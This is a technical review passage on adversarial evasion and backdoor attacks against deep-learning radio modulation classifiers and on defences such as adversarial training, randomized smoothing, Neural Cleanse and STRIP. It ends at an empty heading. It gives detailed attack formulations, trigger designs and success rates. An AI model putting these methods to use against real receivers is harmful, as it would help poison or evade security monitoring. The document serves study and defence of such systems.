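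A two-sample example shows how much channel inversion and the conjugate method can differ. Suppose the channel gains are 1 and 0.1, and the gradient gives both samples equal weight. The attacker has one unit of power, which would raise the estimated loss by 1 if both gains were 1. To invert the channel, it must send the second entry ten times as strongly as the first, so nearly all its power goes into the sample that the channel weakens most. The loss rises by only 0.14, compared with 0.71 for the conjugate method. Even equal power in both entries, with the phases corrected, would raise it by 0.55, so the attacker should correct the channel's phase shifts but not compensate for its attenuation.

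The simulations agree, since channel inversion did poorly compared with the conjugate method. A third method minimises the squared difference between what arrives and a scaled copy of the ideal perturbation p. Apart from its sign, which depends on whether the attack is targeted, the solution for entry j is

d_j = γ · h_j* · p_j / (|h_j|² + λ),

where h_j* is the conjugate, γ the scale and λ a number set by the power limit. If λ is tiny, this amounts to channel inversion. If it is large, the entries become proportional to h_j* · p_j, as in the conjugate method.

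The most harmful attack at most power levels was a non-targeted version of the conjugate method. It divides the power into small steps, recalculates the gradient after each, adds up the steps and transmits the sum once. Kim and colleagues attribute its success to being free to move in any direction, whereas a targeted attack on 11 modulations has only ten directions to choose from. Recalculating the gradient may also help, since their targeted attack calculates only one gradient per label. But it can't be the whole explanation, because a version with the same steps and no channel correction performed poorly.

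### What the attacker has to know

These attackers know the model, the channel and the exact recording, and their perturbation arrives synchronized with the legitimate signal. It is almost impossible for an outsider to meet all these conditions at once. At a million samples per second, a recording of 128 samples lasts 128 microseconds. An attacker who doesn't know the content in advance has to receive the signal before calculating the gradient, and by then it is too late to perturb it.

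An attacker is more likely to know the channel on some links than on others. If a receiver also transmits on the same frequency, the attacker can estimate the channel from those transmissions, because the path is the same in both directions. The regulator's monitoring receiver in the earlier example never transmits, so the pirate has nothing to measure.

Kim and colleagues relax the assumptions one at a time. For an attacker who knows only the statistics of the channel, they draw random channels from its distribution, calculate an attack for each, and use principal component analysis to find the direction these attacks share. For an attacker who doesn't know the recording, they use the true channel to calculate an attack for each of 40 recordings collected earlier, then find the shared direction in the same way.

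The second attacker did more damage, so knowing the channel mattered more in these tests than knowing the recording. At high PNR, this universal perturbation even beat channel inversion by an attacker who knew both. Replacing the principal components with a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses data to a few numbers and reconstructs it, improved the result further, but training the autoencoder took 2,000 perturbations. The two methods performed about equally for the attacker who knew only the channel's statistics.

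In the toy case, if all phases are equally likely, no fixed perturbation moves a linear score in the desired direction on average. This suggests that an attacker who knows only the channel statistics depends on the shape of a particular network's decision boundaries, or on a channel whose phase is not fully random.

For an attacker without access to the model, a substitute was much less useful than it was for Sadeghi and Larsson, who added its perturbation directly to the input. A substitute with the same design as VT-CNN2 but different training data produced attacks about as harmful as those based on channel statistics. When the substitute had one extra hidden layer of 256 units, the attack was only comparable, at high PNR, to one that ignores the channel. Perturbations that transfer easily between models may not do so over a realistic channel.

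### Several receivers

A perturbation matched to one channel is poorly matched to any other. Kim and colleagues simulated two receivers with the same network design but trained on different data and reached through independent channels. An attack designed for the first receiver had no effect on the second.

This helps an attacker who wants to hit one receiver and leave its neighbours alone, but it is an obstacle for one who faces several sensors in different places, such as those of a system that authenticates users by their signals. Kim and colleagues therefore designed a broadcast attack, a single transmission meant to fool every receiver at once. One version calculates a perturbation for each receiver and adds them up with weights. Another version, which worked better at every power level, adds up the gradients, each corrected for its own channel, and searches along that common direction.

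Equal weights worked best when both channels had the same statistics. When the second channel's fading parameter was twice the first's, it was best to give the weaker channel two thirds of the weight and the other channel one third.

Broadcasting one perturbation to fool several receivers takes more power than fooling one. If m linear classifiers require perturbations in unrelated directions, a combined perturbation of fixed length has only 1/√m of that length in each direction. The attacker therefore needs m times the power to move every score as far as it could move one. It also needs to know every channel, model and recording, which Kim and colleagues assume it does. Placing a few receivers apart and comparing their labels therefore looks like a cheap precaution for a defender, though Kim and colleagues did not test it as a defence.

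### Several antennas

An attacker can also have more than one antenna. Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020) simulated this with the same network and data in *Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Antennas Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classifiers*. The classifier's accuracy did not fall as the number of attackers grew when they were separate, had one antenna each and shared a fixed total power. This makes sense because the attackers did not coordinate and each chose its own target label. If two attackers split the power equally, each has 0.71 of the single attacker's amplitude, and if they push the signal in unrelated directions, neither moves it as far toward its target label as the single attacker would.

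With two antennas on one attacker, the result depended on how it used them:

| Use of the two antennas | Result compared with one antenna |
|---|---|
| More power to the weaker channel | Worse |
| More power to the stronger channel | About the same |
| All power to the better antenna for the whole recording | Slightly better |
| Best antenna chosen anew for every sample | Much better |

The first two rows are for the version in which each antenna picks its own target label. Choosing the antenna sample by sample also worked when the two channels were correlated, and adding antennas helped further, mostly at low PNR. Gaussian noise sent through the same chosen antennas did little harm.

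The large improvement in the last row depends on the simulation giving each of the 128 samples its own channel gain, so that the best antenna often changes from one sample to the next. Real channels usually change more slowly. If the channel gains stay constant for the length of a recording, the same antenna is best for every sample and switching does not help. An attacker could still benefit from two antennas by matching their phases so that both signals add up at the receiver, but Kim and colleagues do not report an improvement of that kind.

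### A perturbation that doesn't need perfect timing

Restuccia, D’Oro and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized Wireless Adversarial Deep Learning*, drop the assumption that the attacker knows the recording and transmits in sync with it. They also use a more realistic channel. Instead of multiplying each sample by one gain, the channel adds up delayed copies:

z[n] = h_0 · x[n] + h_1 · x[n−1] + h_2 · x[n−2] + … + noise.

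Each h_k is the complex gain of an echo that arrives k samples late.

In their jamming attack, the attacker prepares one short waveform and repeats it so that it covers the legitimate transmission wherever that begins. It chooses the waveform to minimise the average score that the classifier gives the true label over a whole set of recordings:

minimise (1/S) · Σ f_true(z_i), with i running from 1 to S.

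The attacker must keep both the waveform's energy and the legitimate receiver's bit error rate below set limits. Too many bit errors would reveal the attack, and the victim may then change frequency or location. To find the waveform, the attacker computes the gradient with respect to the classifier's input and uses the chain rule to carry it back through the channel to the transmitted samples.

For a targeted attack, Restuccia and colleagues maximise the difference between the desired label's score and the true label's, because raising the desired label's score may not be enough to change the classifier's answer. If that score rises from 0.1 to 0.4 while the true label's falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the classifier still chooses the true label. Their general formulation gives every label a weight, positive to raise its score and negative to lower it. It covers both jamming and an attack in which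 the attacker transmits alone and imitates another class of signal.

In simulation, the jamming attack targeted a network that classified signals from the RML2018.01A dataset with 60% accuracy. The attack cut accuracy to about 20% without fading, and to about 30% with fading and a strong attacker signal. The attacker could make signals look like most digital modulations, but rarely like AM, FM or GMSK (a smooth form of frequency modulation).

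The perturbation was less effective after passing through the fading channel, but it was still harmful. However, Restuccia and colleagues worked from stored recordings and did not measure bit errors, so the limit meant to keep the attack hidden was in their formulation but not in their experiment.

### A test on real radios

An extended article with the same title, *Generalized Wireless Adversarial Deep Learning* (Restuccia, D'Oro and colleagues, 2022), adds a hardware experiment. It uses a different classifier, which identifies individual transmitters by tiny imperfections in their electronics, a technique called radio fingerprinting.

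The testbed has 64 antennas hung from the ceiling of an office of about 208 square metres. Five radios of the same model sent an identical Wi-Fi signal, and a neural network told them apart with 59% accuracy. Five other radios then tried to impersonate them. The impersonators succeeded 20% of the time when they sent their own signals, which is the rate expected from guessing among five. Replaying recordings of the legitimate radios raised this to only 30%, because the replayed signals had passed through different channels and electronics from the originals.

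Restuccia and colleagues then trained a network called FIRNet to alter the attacker's signal. Its filters replace each sample with a weighted sum of that sample and the ones before it. At the start of training, the filters leave the signal almost unchanged. The attacker transmits the filtered signal, observes the target classifier's scores, and adjusts the weights to raise the score of the radio it wants to imitate. With a tight limit on the weights, the method failed, and the classifier put every signal in a single class. The method succeeded 79% of the time with a looser limit, and 97% of the time with 20 weights and a still looser limit.

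FIRNet doesn't need to measure the channel, because its training signals pass through the real one and the scores reflect its effects. This is strong evidence that an attacker can learn to compensate for a real channel when it gets feedback. However, few targets publish the scores that FIRNet uses as feedback. Restuccia and colleagues suggest that acknowledgements from the receiver could replace them, but a silent monitor sends none. The attacker also transmitted alone, so it did not have to combine its perturbation with somebody else's signal.

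The hardware result therefore does not test the central claim about modulation classifiers, which is that an outsider can change the label by transmitting a weak perturbation that combines with another station's signal at the right phase. Real recordings, such as those Li and colleagues collected, test this claim only if the perturbation was also sent over the air.

### A sender that hides its own modulation

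The attacker's problem becomes much easier if it is also the sender. It knows its signal in advance and has no trouble with synchronisation. The signal and the perturbation also leave the same antenna and pass through the same channel, so with a single gain the receiver records

y = h · (s + d) + n.

When the sender transmits both the signal and the perturbation, the channel scales and rotates them together, so their relative phase stays as the sender chose it. This is the case for the pirate station and for a legitimate sender who wants to hide from an eavesdropper.

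In *The Best Defense Is a Good Offense*, Hameed, György and Gündüz (2019) study a legitimate sender that perturbs its own signal to fool an eavesdropper's modulation classifier. An eavesdropper who can't identify the modulation will probably fail to decode the data or to jam it efficiently. The intended receiver must still recover the message without knowing the perturbation. The simulation includes noise but no fading.

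The perturbation had about 7% of the signal's energy, a PSR of −11.5 dB. Hameed and colleagues calculated it by projected gradient descent against a convolutional network trained on eight modulations. At 20 dB SNR, the eavesdropper's accuracy changed as follows:

| Modulation | No perturbation | Perturbed |
|---|---|---|
| 8PSK | 98.6% | 1.7% |
| GFSK | 100% | 2.0% |
| QPSK | 99.6% | 7.0% |
| PAM4 | 100% | 9.6% |
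| 16-QAM | 48.0% | 37.6% |
| 64-QAM | 52.6% | 37.6% |
| BPSK | 100% | 76.0% |
| CPFSK | 100% | 96.3% |

GFSK and CPFSK encode bits in the signal's frequency, and PAM4 uses four amplitudes along one line. The classifier's average accuracy over the eight modulations falls from 87% to 33%, but a sender that uses CPFSK gets almost no protection. The sender adds the perturbation before the channel adds noise, so the noise partly covers it, and below a signal-to-noise ratio of about −5 dB the perturbation makes little difference.

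### The price in bit errors

To the intended receiver, the perturbation is more interference. The damage depends on the distance between the points of the modulation. Spread evenly, a perturbation with 7% of the signal's energy moves each sample by about 0.27 when the signal's average power is 1. An error occurs when a point moves more than halfway to its neighbour, a distance of 0.71 in QPSK, 0.32 in 16-QAM and 0.15 in 64-QAM. The receiver's filter removes some of the perturbation, so the actual danger is lower than this comparison implies, but the order of the modulations is right. At 10 dB SNR, Hameed and colleagues found no bit errors in BPSK, QPSK, GFSK and CPFSK, even with perturbations twice as long. Errors were severe in 64-QAM and somewhat less so in 16-QAM.

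The sender can take bit errors into account when it calculates the perturbation. Hameed and colleagues tried adding a penalty for bit errors to the objective, and changing the signal only in directions that leave the error rate unchanged. A count of wrong bits has no gradient, so they estimated one by nudging the signal at random and recounting the errors. At 12 dB SNR and above, both methods fooled the eavesdropper about as well as before and caused fewer errors, although 64-QAM still had many more than without a perturbation.

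A stronger error-correcting code also reduces the bit errors that secrecy causes, but it slows the link. The original code turned every two data bits into three transmitted bits. With a code that turns every data bit into two transmitted bits, the error-aware method reached zero errors in 64-QAM from 16 dB upwards, but the link carried a quarter less data.

The attack's success also depends on how well the eavesdropper has trained its model. A model trained on all SNR levels, starting with the cleanest signals and gradually adding noisier ones, was much harder to fool. It identified more than 60% of signals even under an idealised perturbation that the sender could calculate only if it knew the noise at the eavesdropper. Hameed and colleagues then lowered the accuracy again by using stronger perturbations and the slower code.

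A closely related method by Flowers, Buehrer and Headley trains a neural network at the transmitter to modify the signal so that the eavesdropper makes mistakes while the bit error rate stays low.

### Training on attacked examples

The most direct defence for a classifier is adversarial training. The defender recalculates the attacked examples at each step, so that they fool the model as it currently stands. In symbols, the defender looks for the weights that minimise the average of

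max L(x + r), over all r with ‖r‖ ≤ ε,

where ε is the longest perturbation that the model should withstand. The maximum is as hard to find here as it is for an attacker, so in practice the defender substitutes an attack such as projected gradient descent. With ten gradient steps per recording, training takes roughly ten times as much computation as usual.

Li and colleagues' results show that adversarial training can help considerably. Kim and colleagues object that the receiver has to know what kind of attack to expect. A model trained against a single-step attack, for example, may fail against one that takes many steps. The receiver doesn't need to know the attacker's channel if it trains against the worst perturbations of a given received power, because these cover every channel-aware attack of that power. But the training gives no guarantee, because it covers only the perturbations that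 the defender's own attack finds.

### Randomized smoothing

Kim and colleagues chose randomized smoothing, a defence that requires no assumption about the attacker's method. The defender adds random Gaussian noise to the recordings during both training and use. In use, the system classifies many noisy copies of each recording and returns the most frequent label. A small, precisely aimed perturbation therefore succeeds only if it changes the most frequent label across the copies.

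Kim and colleagues added ten noisy copies of every recording to the training data. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 or 0.005 improved accuracy at every PNR they tested. More copies improved it further but made training longer, and stronger noise reduced accuracy. Some of the benefit is unrelated to attacks. They note that the network has more weights than there are training recordings, so extra noisy examples help it anyway.

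The vote can also support a guarantee, for which they rely on work by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter. Let σ be the standard deviation of the added noise and p the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label. If p is above one half, no perturbation shorter than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the winner. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and equals 2.33 for p = 0.99. The certificate holds for any perturbation of that length, however the attacker computed it. It refers to the perturbation as received, so it holds for every channel and any number of antennas.

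The difficulty is that R is small. Suppose the smoothing noise is as strong as the receiver noise, which lowers the SNR by 3 dB. In a recording of 256 numbers, a perturbation with a PNR of 0 dB has length √256 · σ = 16σ. At p = 0.99 the certificate covers only 2.33σ, which corresponds to a PNR of about −17 dB, so even an attack with a tenth of the noise's power (−10 dB) falls outside it. To certify resistance at 0 dB, the defender would need smoothing noise with about 47 times the power of the receiver noise. A signal received at 10 dB SNR would then reach the classifier at about −7 dB, and the classifier would still have to give the same answer 99% of the time.

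The defender doesn't know p exactly either and has to estimate it from a limited number of copies. Kim and colleagues use 20 copies, and their classifier abstains if a statistical test finds the vote too close. In one of their two examples, an attacker had perturbed a 64-QAM signal so that the undefended classifier called it 16-QAM. The vote was 14 to 6 for 64-QAM. If the two labels were equally likely, a vote at least this lopsided would occur 11.5% of the time. This is above the 5% they allow, so the classifier abstained even though the majority was right. It would have answered if the vote had been 15 to 5. In the other example, all 20 copies of a perturbed 64-QAM signal got the correct label.

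Even if all 20 votes agree, they show with 95% confidence only that p is at least 0.86, which gives a radius of about 1.1σ. To show that p is at least 0.99, the system would have to classify about 300 copies of each recording and get the same label for all of them.

The certificate guarantees that the label won't change within the radius, with a small chance of error from the sampling, but the label may still be wrong. It also doesn't limit what the attacker can transmit, so an attacker can exceed the radius by moving closer or raising its power. The regulator's system could treat abstentions as a reason for a closer look, but an attacker who only wants to stop a receiver from recognising signals would succeed each time the classifier abstained.

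## Backdoors in modulation classifiers

A backdoor attacker creates a weakness in the model during training, whereas an evasion attacker must exploit weaknesses the finished model already has. The backdoor attacker can choose a weakness that is easy to trigger by radio, and triggering it later requires no gradient and often no knowledge of the model. The difficulty is instead in getting altered recordings, and usually altered labels, into the training data.

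### A rotation as the trigger

Davaslioglu and Sagduyu (2019), in *Trojan Attacks on Wireless Signal Classification with Adversarial Machine Learning*, used a simple trigger, a rotation of the signal. They considered a system that accepts only signals with one permitted modulation, much like the regulator's receiver in the earlier example. Their experiments used signals from RML2016.10a and a convolutional network deeper than VT-CNN2.

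The main experiment has two labels, 16-QAM and 8PSK, and the attacker wants 16-QAM signals to pass as 8PSK. The attacker picks some 16-QAM training recordings at random and turns every I/Q point by the same angle θ:

I′ = I · cos θ − Q · sin θ

Q′ = I · sin θ + Q · cos θ

The attacker then relabels these recordings as 8PSK, and the defender trains a model on the mixture. To use the backdoor, the attacker transmits 16-QAM rotated by θ.

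With θ = 10 degrees, the point (1, 0) becomes (0.985, 0.174). Its power is 0.985² + 0.174² = 1, the same as before, so a defender can't find the trigger by measuring power. The angle must not be a multiple of 90 degrees, because that would map the square 16-QAM grid onto itself.

With 100 poisoned recordings, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time at every SNR. Davaslioglu and Sagduyu describe these 100 recordings as 10% of all samples. Since the dataset has 1,000 recordings of each modulation at each SNR, the 10% seems to refer to the 16-QAM recordings at one SNR. The poisoned share of the two-modulation training set would then be roughly 5%. Even with 400 poisoned recordings, accuracy on clean signals stayed very close to that of a model trained on clean data.

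### The phase offset of a real channel

Every radio channel also rotates the signal. If a channel rotates it by 40 degrees, a transmission with the 10-degree trigger arrives rotated by 50 degrees, the same as an ordinary transmission through a channel that rotates it by 50 degrees. The receiver can measure only the sum of the channel's phase and the trigger's angle. If every channel phase is equally likely, so is every sum, with or without the trigger, and no classifier can learn to tell the two cases apart.

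The trigger also disappears if the receiver estimates and corrects the incoming signal's phase before classification, because the correction removes both rotations. The attack therefore works only if the classifier receives signals with uncorrected phases and those phases vary little on the link.

Davaslioglu and Sagduyu write that the attacker does not need to know the channel. They support this by showing that the attack works at all SNR levels, but SNR does not measure phase. They varied the SNR, the trigger's angle and the number of poisoned recordings, but not the channel's phase. Their high success rate implies that the phases in the test data were fairly stable, since uniformly random phases would have hidden the trigger.

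Their test of a defence supports this reading. The defender rotated the training recordings by random angles so that the angle no longer carried information. At 10 dB SNR, accuracy on clean signals fell from 80% to 52%. When the receiver also rotated each incoming signal at random, accuracy fell to 37%. The test presumably covered more than two modulations, since guessing between two labels would give 50%. Davaslioglu and Sagduyu conclude that random rotation reduces accuracy too much to be a useful defence.

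The size of the loss also shows how heavily the network relied on absolute phase, even though rotating a signal doesn't change its modulation type: 16-QAM is still 16-QAM at any angle. A receiver that monitors unfamiliar transmitters can't expect a stable phase, so its classifier has to handle random rotations anyway. A fixed rotation no longer works as a trigger on a classifier that can.

An attacker can also use the channel itself as the trigger. *A Channel-Triggered Backdoor Attack on Wireless Semantic Image Reconstruction* (2025) considers a system that sends images with learned models. The backdoored receiver reconstructs a picture of the attacker's choice under one particular channel condition, and the correct picture otherwise. The attacker needs full control of training.

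### Looking for outliers and clusters

Davaslioglu and Sagduyu also tried to detect the poisoned recordings from the network's activations, the outputs of its last hidden layer, which represent a recording just before the network assigns a label. If the network computes the label "8PSK" differently for a poisoned 16-QAM recording than for a real 8PSK recording, their activations may differ.

One detector uses the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that a few extreme values barely affect. It is the median of the values' distances from their own median. The detector divides each value's distance from the median by 1.4826 times this deviation to get an anomaly index, and flags any value whose index is above 2. For example, if five recordings have the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the median is 3, the distances from it are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 7, and the median distance is 1. The value 10 has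 an index of 7/1.4826, or about 4.7, so it is flagged. The detector could not reliably separate poisoned recordings from clean ones when only 48 recordings per label were poisoned, but the difference was clearer with 480.

The other detector uses a method called t-SNE to map the activations into two or three dimensions, where similar recordings form clusters. A second classifier, a support vector machine, then draws a boundary between clean and poisoned recordings. With 80 poisoned recordings, the detector was right more than 98% of the time.

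That result depends on a support vector machine, which learns from examples already labelled as clean or poisoned. A defender who had those labels would not need a detector. The test shows that the two groups lie apart on the map, but in practice a defender would have to find them without labels.

### A clean-label attack

A defender may be able to detect a backdoor attack by checking the labelled recordings, without looking inside the network. Huang, Liu and Wang (2023), in *Hidden Backdoor Attack against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Modulation Classifiers*, point out that rotation does not affect the older statistical methods of recognising modulation. One statistic of this kind is the average fourth power of the amplitude at the symbols. For signals with an average power of 1, it is 1 for 8PSK, whose points all lie on a circle, and 1.32 for 16-QAM. Rotation changes neither value.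 A defender who checks the recordings labelled 8PSK would therefore find values near 1.32 for those that are really 16-QAM, although noise and short recordings make the estimate rough. Similar checks can expose any attack that relabels recordings but leaves their original modulation recognisable.

Huang and colleagues designed an attack to get past this check. The attacker wants 8PSK signals to pass as BPSK, but contributes only correctly labeled BPSK recordings. The trigger is a run of 40 random numbers, which the attacker adds at a random position in a recording of 128 I/Q samples. The trigger never appears openly in the training data.

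The attacker starts with a trained VT-CNN2 and writes f for the features that it computes from a recording. Call an 8PSK recording y, the trigger t and a BPSK recording b. The attacker looks for a tiny change p to the BPSK recording that makes

‖f(y + t) − f(b + p)‖²

as small as possible, while no entry of p exceeds a set limit. The altered recording b + p still looks like BPSK to a person or a statistical test, but its features resemble those of an 8PSK recording with the trigger.

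Suppose the network had only two features, with clean BPSK near (0, 0), clean 8PSK near (10, 0) and triggered 8PSK near (10, 6). The attacker alters some BPSK recordings so that their features move to (10, 6). During training, the classifier has to shift its boundary so that (10, 6) counts as BPSK and (10, 0) still counts as 8PSK. An 8PSK signal with the trigger later has features near (10, 6), so the classifier labels it BPSK.

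In simulation, the attack succeeded almost every time across the SNR range, and errors on clean signals stayed low above about −5 dB. But the attacker needed to poison a large share of the data. At each SNR, the training set had 250 BPSK recordings, 100 of them (40%) poisoned, and 250 8PSK recordings. The defender also fine-tuned a network whose features the attacker could compute. If the defender trained a different network from scratch, the features might no longer match.

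Huang and colleagues found that clustering can detect their own attack, and their version does not need poisoned examples to be marked in advance. It takes all recordings with one label, reduces their activations to a few dimensions and splits them into two groups with the standard k-means algorithm. The BPSK recordings fell into two distinct groups, while the 8PSK recordings did not. The attacker had given the poisoned recordings the features of another modulation, which made them easy to separate. A shorter trigger makes detection harder, but the attack needs a trigger of about 25 numbers to work well, and the clustering was already reliable at that length.

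### Distortion from a power amplifier

In *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-based Modulation Classification*, a 2025 conference paper, Salmi and Bogucka (2026) create the trigger in the transmitter's hardware. A power amplifier can't produce signals above a certain amplitude, so it clips the peaks. In their model, a sample below the threshold A passes unchanged, and a stronger one is reduced to amplitude A but keeps its phase.

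The signals use OFDM, which spreads data over many narrow frequencies at once. When the waves on these frequencies line up, their sum has a high peak, so clipping is normal. The attacker looks for samples with an amplitude between 0.9A and A, where A is the level at which the amplifier clips, and raises them slightly above A. If A = 1, a sample of 0.95 is raised to a little more than 1, and the amplifier clips it to exactly 1. A sample of 0.8 is left unchanged.

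The threshold in the simulation was 3 dB above the average signal level. If OFDM samples are distributed like Gaussian noise, about 14% exceed that threshold without the attack, and the attacker pushes another 6% over it. The poisoning therefore increases a distortion that clean signals already contain.

At 8 dB SNR, the amplifier attack succeeded about 95% of the time with a poisoning rate of 5%. To match this, the rotation attack needed a poisoning rate of 12%, and an attack by Vavilapalli and colleagues (2024), which adds random vectors to I and Q, needed 15%. With the poisoning rate fixed at 5%, the amplifier attack's success rate stayed above 92% from −8 to 10 dB, while the rates for the two earlier attacks fell below 80% and 70% at low SNR. Accuracy on clean signals stayed within about two percentage points of the unattacked model's.

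Salmi and Bogucka call the attack physical because the attacker alters the signals before anyone records them. They argue that security monitoring makes it impractical to tamper with a stored dataset. Yet their attacker also changes the labels to the target modulation, which still requires editing the dataset or controlling the labelling. They simulated the whole experiment, including the amplifier.

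The attacker can't calculate the amplifier's distortion exactly, so it trains a neural network to imitate the amplifier from examples of its input and output. The difference between the network's predictions with and without the poison serves as the trigger. To activate the backdoor, the attacker transmits this difference while someone else is transmitting. The simulation adds it directly to the test signals.

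Salmi and Bogucka rely on the 2019 paper for the claim that fading does not affect the trigger. But in that attack, the trigger was a rotation of the attacker's own signal, so both passed through the same channel. A trigger from a second transmitter has its own channel gain, phase and timing. Kim and colleagues' evasion results suggest that ignoring these effects can make an attack fail, although a trigger might tolerate more distortion than an evasion perturbation.

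### Neural Cleanse and STRIP

Salmi and Bogucka tested their amplifier trigger against three detectors from image recognition. One of them, Neural Cleanse, searches for the trigger by calculating, for each label, the smallest pattern that sends inputs from the other classes to that label. A label that needs a much smaller pattern than the rest may have a backdoor. Neural Cleanse measures this difference with an anomaly index based on the median absolute deviation and flags values above 2. All 11 modulations had values between 0.92 and 1.13, so it flagged none.

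STRIP examines one input at a time. It disturbs the input in many ways, for instance by adding other signals to it, and records the model's labels. The labels for a clean input should vary, while a strong trigger should keep forcing the same label. The detector measures this variety by the entropy

H = −Σ p_i · log p_i,

where p_i is the probability of label i. If every copy gets the same label, H is zero, and it is highest when all labels are equally likely. The average was 1.83 for clean signals and 1.81 for triggered ones, which is too small a difference to separate them.

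The third detector was activation clustering. To judge whether two groups are really separate, Salmi and Bogucka used the silhouette score. For one recording, it is

(b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is the average distance to the recording's own group and b the average distance to the other group. Distances of 1 and 5 give a score of 0.8, a clear separation. Distances of 1 and 1.08 give about 0.07, which was the score in the experiment. They expected at least 0.4 for a successful detection.

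### A trigger placed by an explanation method

In the amplifier attack, the signal's peaks determine where the trigger goes. *On the Vulnerability of Deep Automatic Modulation Classifiers to Explainable Backdoor Threats* (Salmi and Bogucka, 2026) instead chooses the position with SHAP, an explanation method that estimates how much each part of an input contributes to the model's output.

They divide each OFDM symbol, here a block of 640 samples, into 10 or 20 windows. They replace random combinations of windows with stretches of other signals and measure how the score for the target label changes when they restore one original window. If restoring a window raises the score from 0.2 to 0.5 in one combination and from 0.3 to 0.4 in another, its average contribution is 0.2. They put the trigger in the window with the highest average contribution over many signals and combinations. The trigger's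 values combine the typical shape of the target class in that window with the direction in which the class varies most.

This design also handles channel phase. Before comparing windows, the attacker rotates each one so that its average point lies on the positive I axis, which keeps absolute phase from affecting the choice of position. The attacker then adds the trigger before transmission, so the channel rotates the signal and trigger together. The simulation gave every symbol a random phase from the full circle, which would have hidden a simple rotation trigger.

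Against a convolutional classifier, the attack succeeded 68.7% of the time at −16 dB SNR, 79.4% at 8 dB and 80.3% at 16 dB. Vavilapalli and colleagues' attack reached 41.4% at −16 dB and 80.5% at 16 dB, so the advantage was limited to weak signals. Salmi and Bogucka's poisoning rate of about 4% is the share of altered samples within a signal, so it is not comparable with the amplifier attack's 5%, which is the share of poisoned symbols in the training set.

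At −16 dB, the noise is 40 times as strong as the signal, and the trigger is at least 15 dB weaker than the signal. The result there is hard to interpret without knowing how often the backdoored model chose the target label when the trigger was absent, which Salmi and Bogucka do not report.

The stated threat model gives the attacker access only to the training data, not to the model's weights, gradients or design. But SHAP needs a model's scores, so the attacker must also be able to query the target model or use a substitute. The attack worked about equally well against a recurrent and a fully connected network, so an attacker may not need the exact target model.

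### A trigger trained together with the model

An attacker who runs the training can adjust the model and the trigger to each other. In *RF Domain Backdoor Attack on Signal Classification Via Stealthy Trigger*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues consider a developer who pays an outside company to train a classifier. A dishonest employee starts with random noise as the trigger, then alternates between improving the trigger and improving the model's weights. The objective rewards correct labels on clean data and the target label on triggered data, and penalises large changes to the signal.

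The test used a residual network and 24 modulations at 30 dB SNR. The version of the attack that changed labels succeeded on essentially 100% of triggered signals. Accuracy on clean signals was 92.1% to 92.5%, compared with 92.5% for an unattacked model. Poisoning 1.4% of the training data was enough for the attack to work. Neural Cleanse did not detect the backdoor (the anomaly index was below 2), and STRIP could not separate triggered signals from clean ones.

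Tang and colleagues also present a clean-label version, which succeeded at least 99.5% of the time. It leaves the labels alone but changes the training objective. For each poisoned recording, the objective contains the term

1 / L(triggered recording, true label),

where L is the loss. This term gets smaller as the loss rises, so the training rewards the model for getting poisoned recordings wrong. Ordinary training on the same data would reward the correct label. An inspector who looked only at the data would find nothing suspicious about the labels, but someone who merely contributed that data could not carry out the attack. The published formula also contains no target label, although Tang and colleagues report success for chosen targets.

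They measure stealth as the ratio of the trigger's energy to the signal's, and consider any ratio below 1 stealthy. This limit is generous, because at 1 the trigger would be as strong as the signal. The measured ratios were about 0.012 (−19 dB) with changed labels and up to 0.091 (−10 dB) in the clean-label version. At 30 dB SNR, these triggers are about 11 and 20 dB stronger than the noise, whereas Sadeghi and Larsson consider a perturbation quasi-imperceptible only if it is no stronger than the noise.

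The trigger also occupies at most a tenth of the samples, so in the clean-label version with the highest value, its power in those samples is at least nine tenths of the signal's. Such a trigger may be hard to see on a plot of all the I/Q points, because its points fall in the same area as the signal's. But a receiver that compared each sample with its neighbours might detect it.

Once the classifier is deployed, the attacker inserts the trigger through malware on the receiver. This avoids the difficulties of the radio channel but assumes direct access to the classifier's input. An attacker with that access could also use an ordinary evasion attack or replace the recording altogether.

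### Why the detectors disagree

Salmi and Bogucka compared their explanation-guided trigger with two earlier attacks. Together with their results for the amplifier trigger, the comparison shows how much the outcome depends on the attack:

| Trigger | Neural Cleanse, anomaly index | STRIP, confidence | Activation clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors in I and Q | 2.6 | 95% | 72.2% detected |
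| Weak noise at random positions | 1.1 | 60% | 29.3% detected |
| Explanation-guided | 0.92 to 1.13 | 54% | 8.15% detected |
| Amplifier distortion | 0.92 to 1.13 | Below 54% | Silhouette score of 0.07 |

All three detectors caught the random vectors, so they can work on radio signals. The figures for the two newer triggers come only from their designers. The Neural Cleanse range is identical for both triggers and the STRIP figures are almost the same, which is surprising because the triggers and signal lengths differ. An independent test would be useful.

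Activation clustering works only if the network represents poisoned recordings differently from genuine recordings with the same label. Huang and colleagues' method guarantees a difference because it gives BPSK recordings the features of triggered 8PSK, but a backdoor can work without this difference. Salmi and Bogucka attribute their result to the amplifier's distortion, which spreads across all frequencies and resembles the distortion in clean signals.

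The tests also differ in method. In the 2019 test, a classifier with access to the correct answers drew the boundary, while in the later papers k-means had to find the groups without them. Huang and colleagues also examined the recordings of one label at a time. Salmi and Bogucka describe clustering clean and triggered test signals but do not mention separating them by label. If the signals included all 11 modulations, two clusters would probably reflect differences between modulations, and the clustering could miss the trigger.

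Neural Cleanse looks for one fixed pattern to add to every input. A rotation is not such a pattern, because its effect depends on the sample. Salmi and Bogucka give a similar reason why Neural Cleanse misses the amplifier trigger, which is that clipping is not additive. Their explanation is incomplete, because their attacker does add the trigger to the signal when the classifier is in use. But the added signal varies between tests, which may be enough to make a search for a single pattern fail.

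Neural Cleanse missed Tang and colleagues' trigger even though the trigger is a fixed pattern. This may be because modulation classifiers are very sensitive to universal perturbations even without a backdoor. Neural Cleanse looks for a label that inputs can be pushed toward with a much smaller pattern than other labels require. If a small pattern is enough for almost any label, the backdoored label will not stand out.

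STRIP seems to fail in two opposite ways. In the amplifier test, the labels of triggered signals varied as much as those of clean signals, so the trigger did not survive the disturbance. In Tang and colleagues' test, the entropy was between 0 and 0.4 for both kinds of signal, out of a possible 3.2 with 24 labels, so the labels of clean signals hardly varied either. The detector works only if the disturbance is strong enough to confuse the model about clean signals but too weak to destroy the trigger. For some radio signals, there may be no disturbance that meets both conditions.

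### Removing a backdoor

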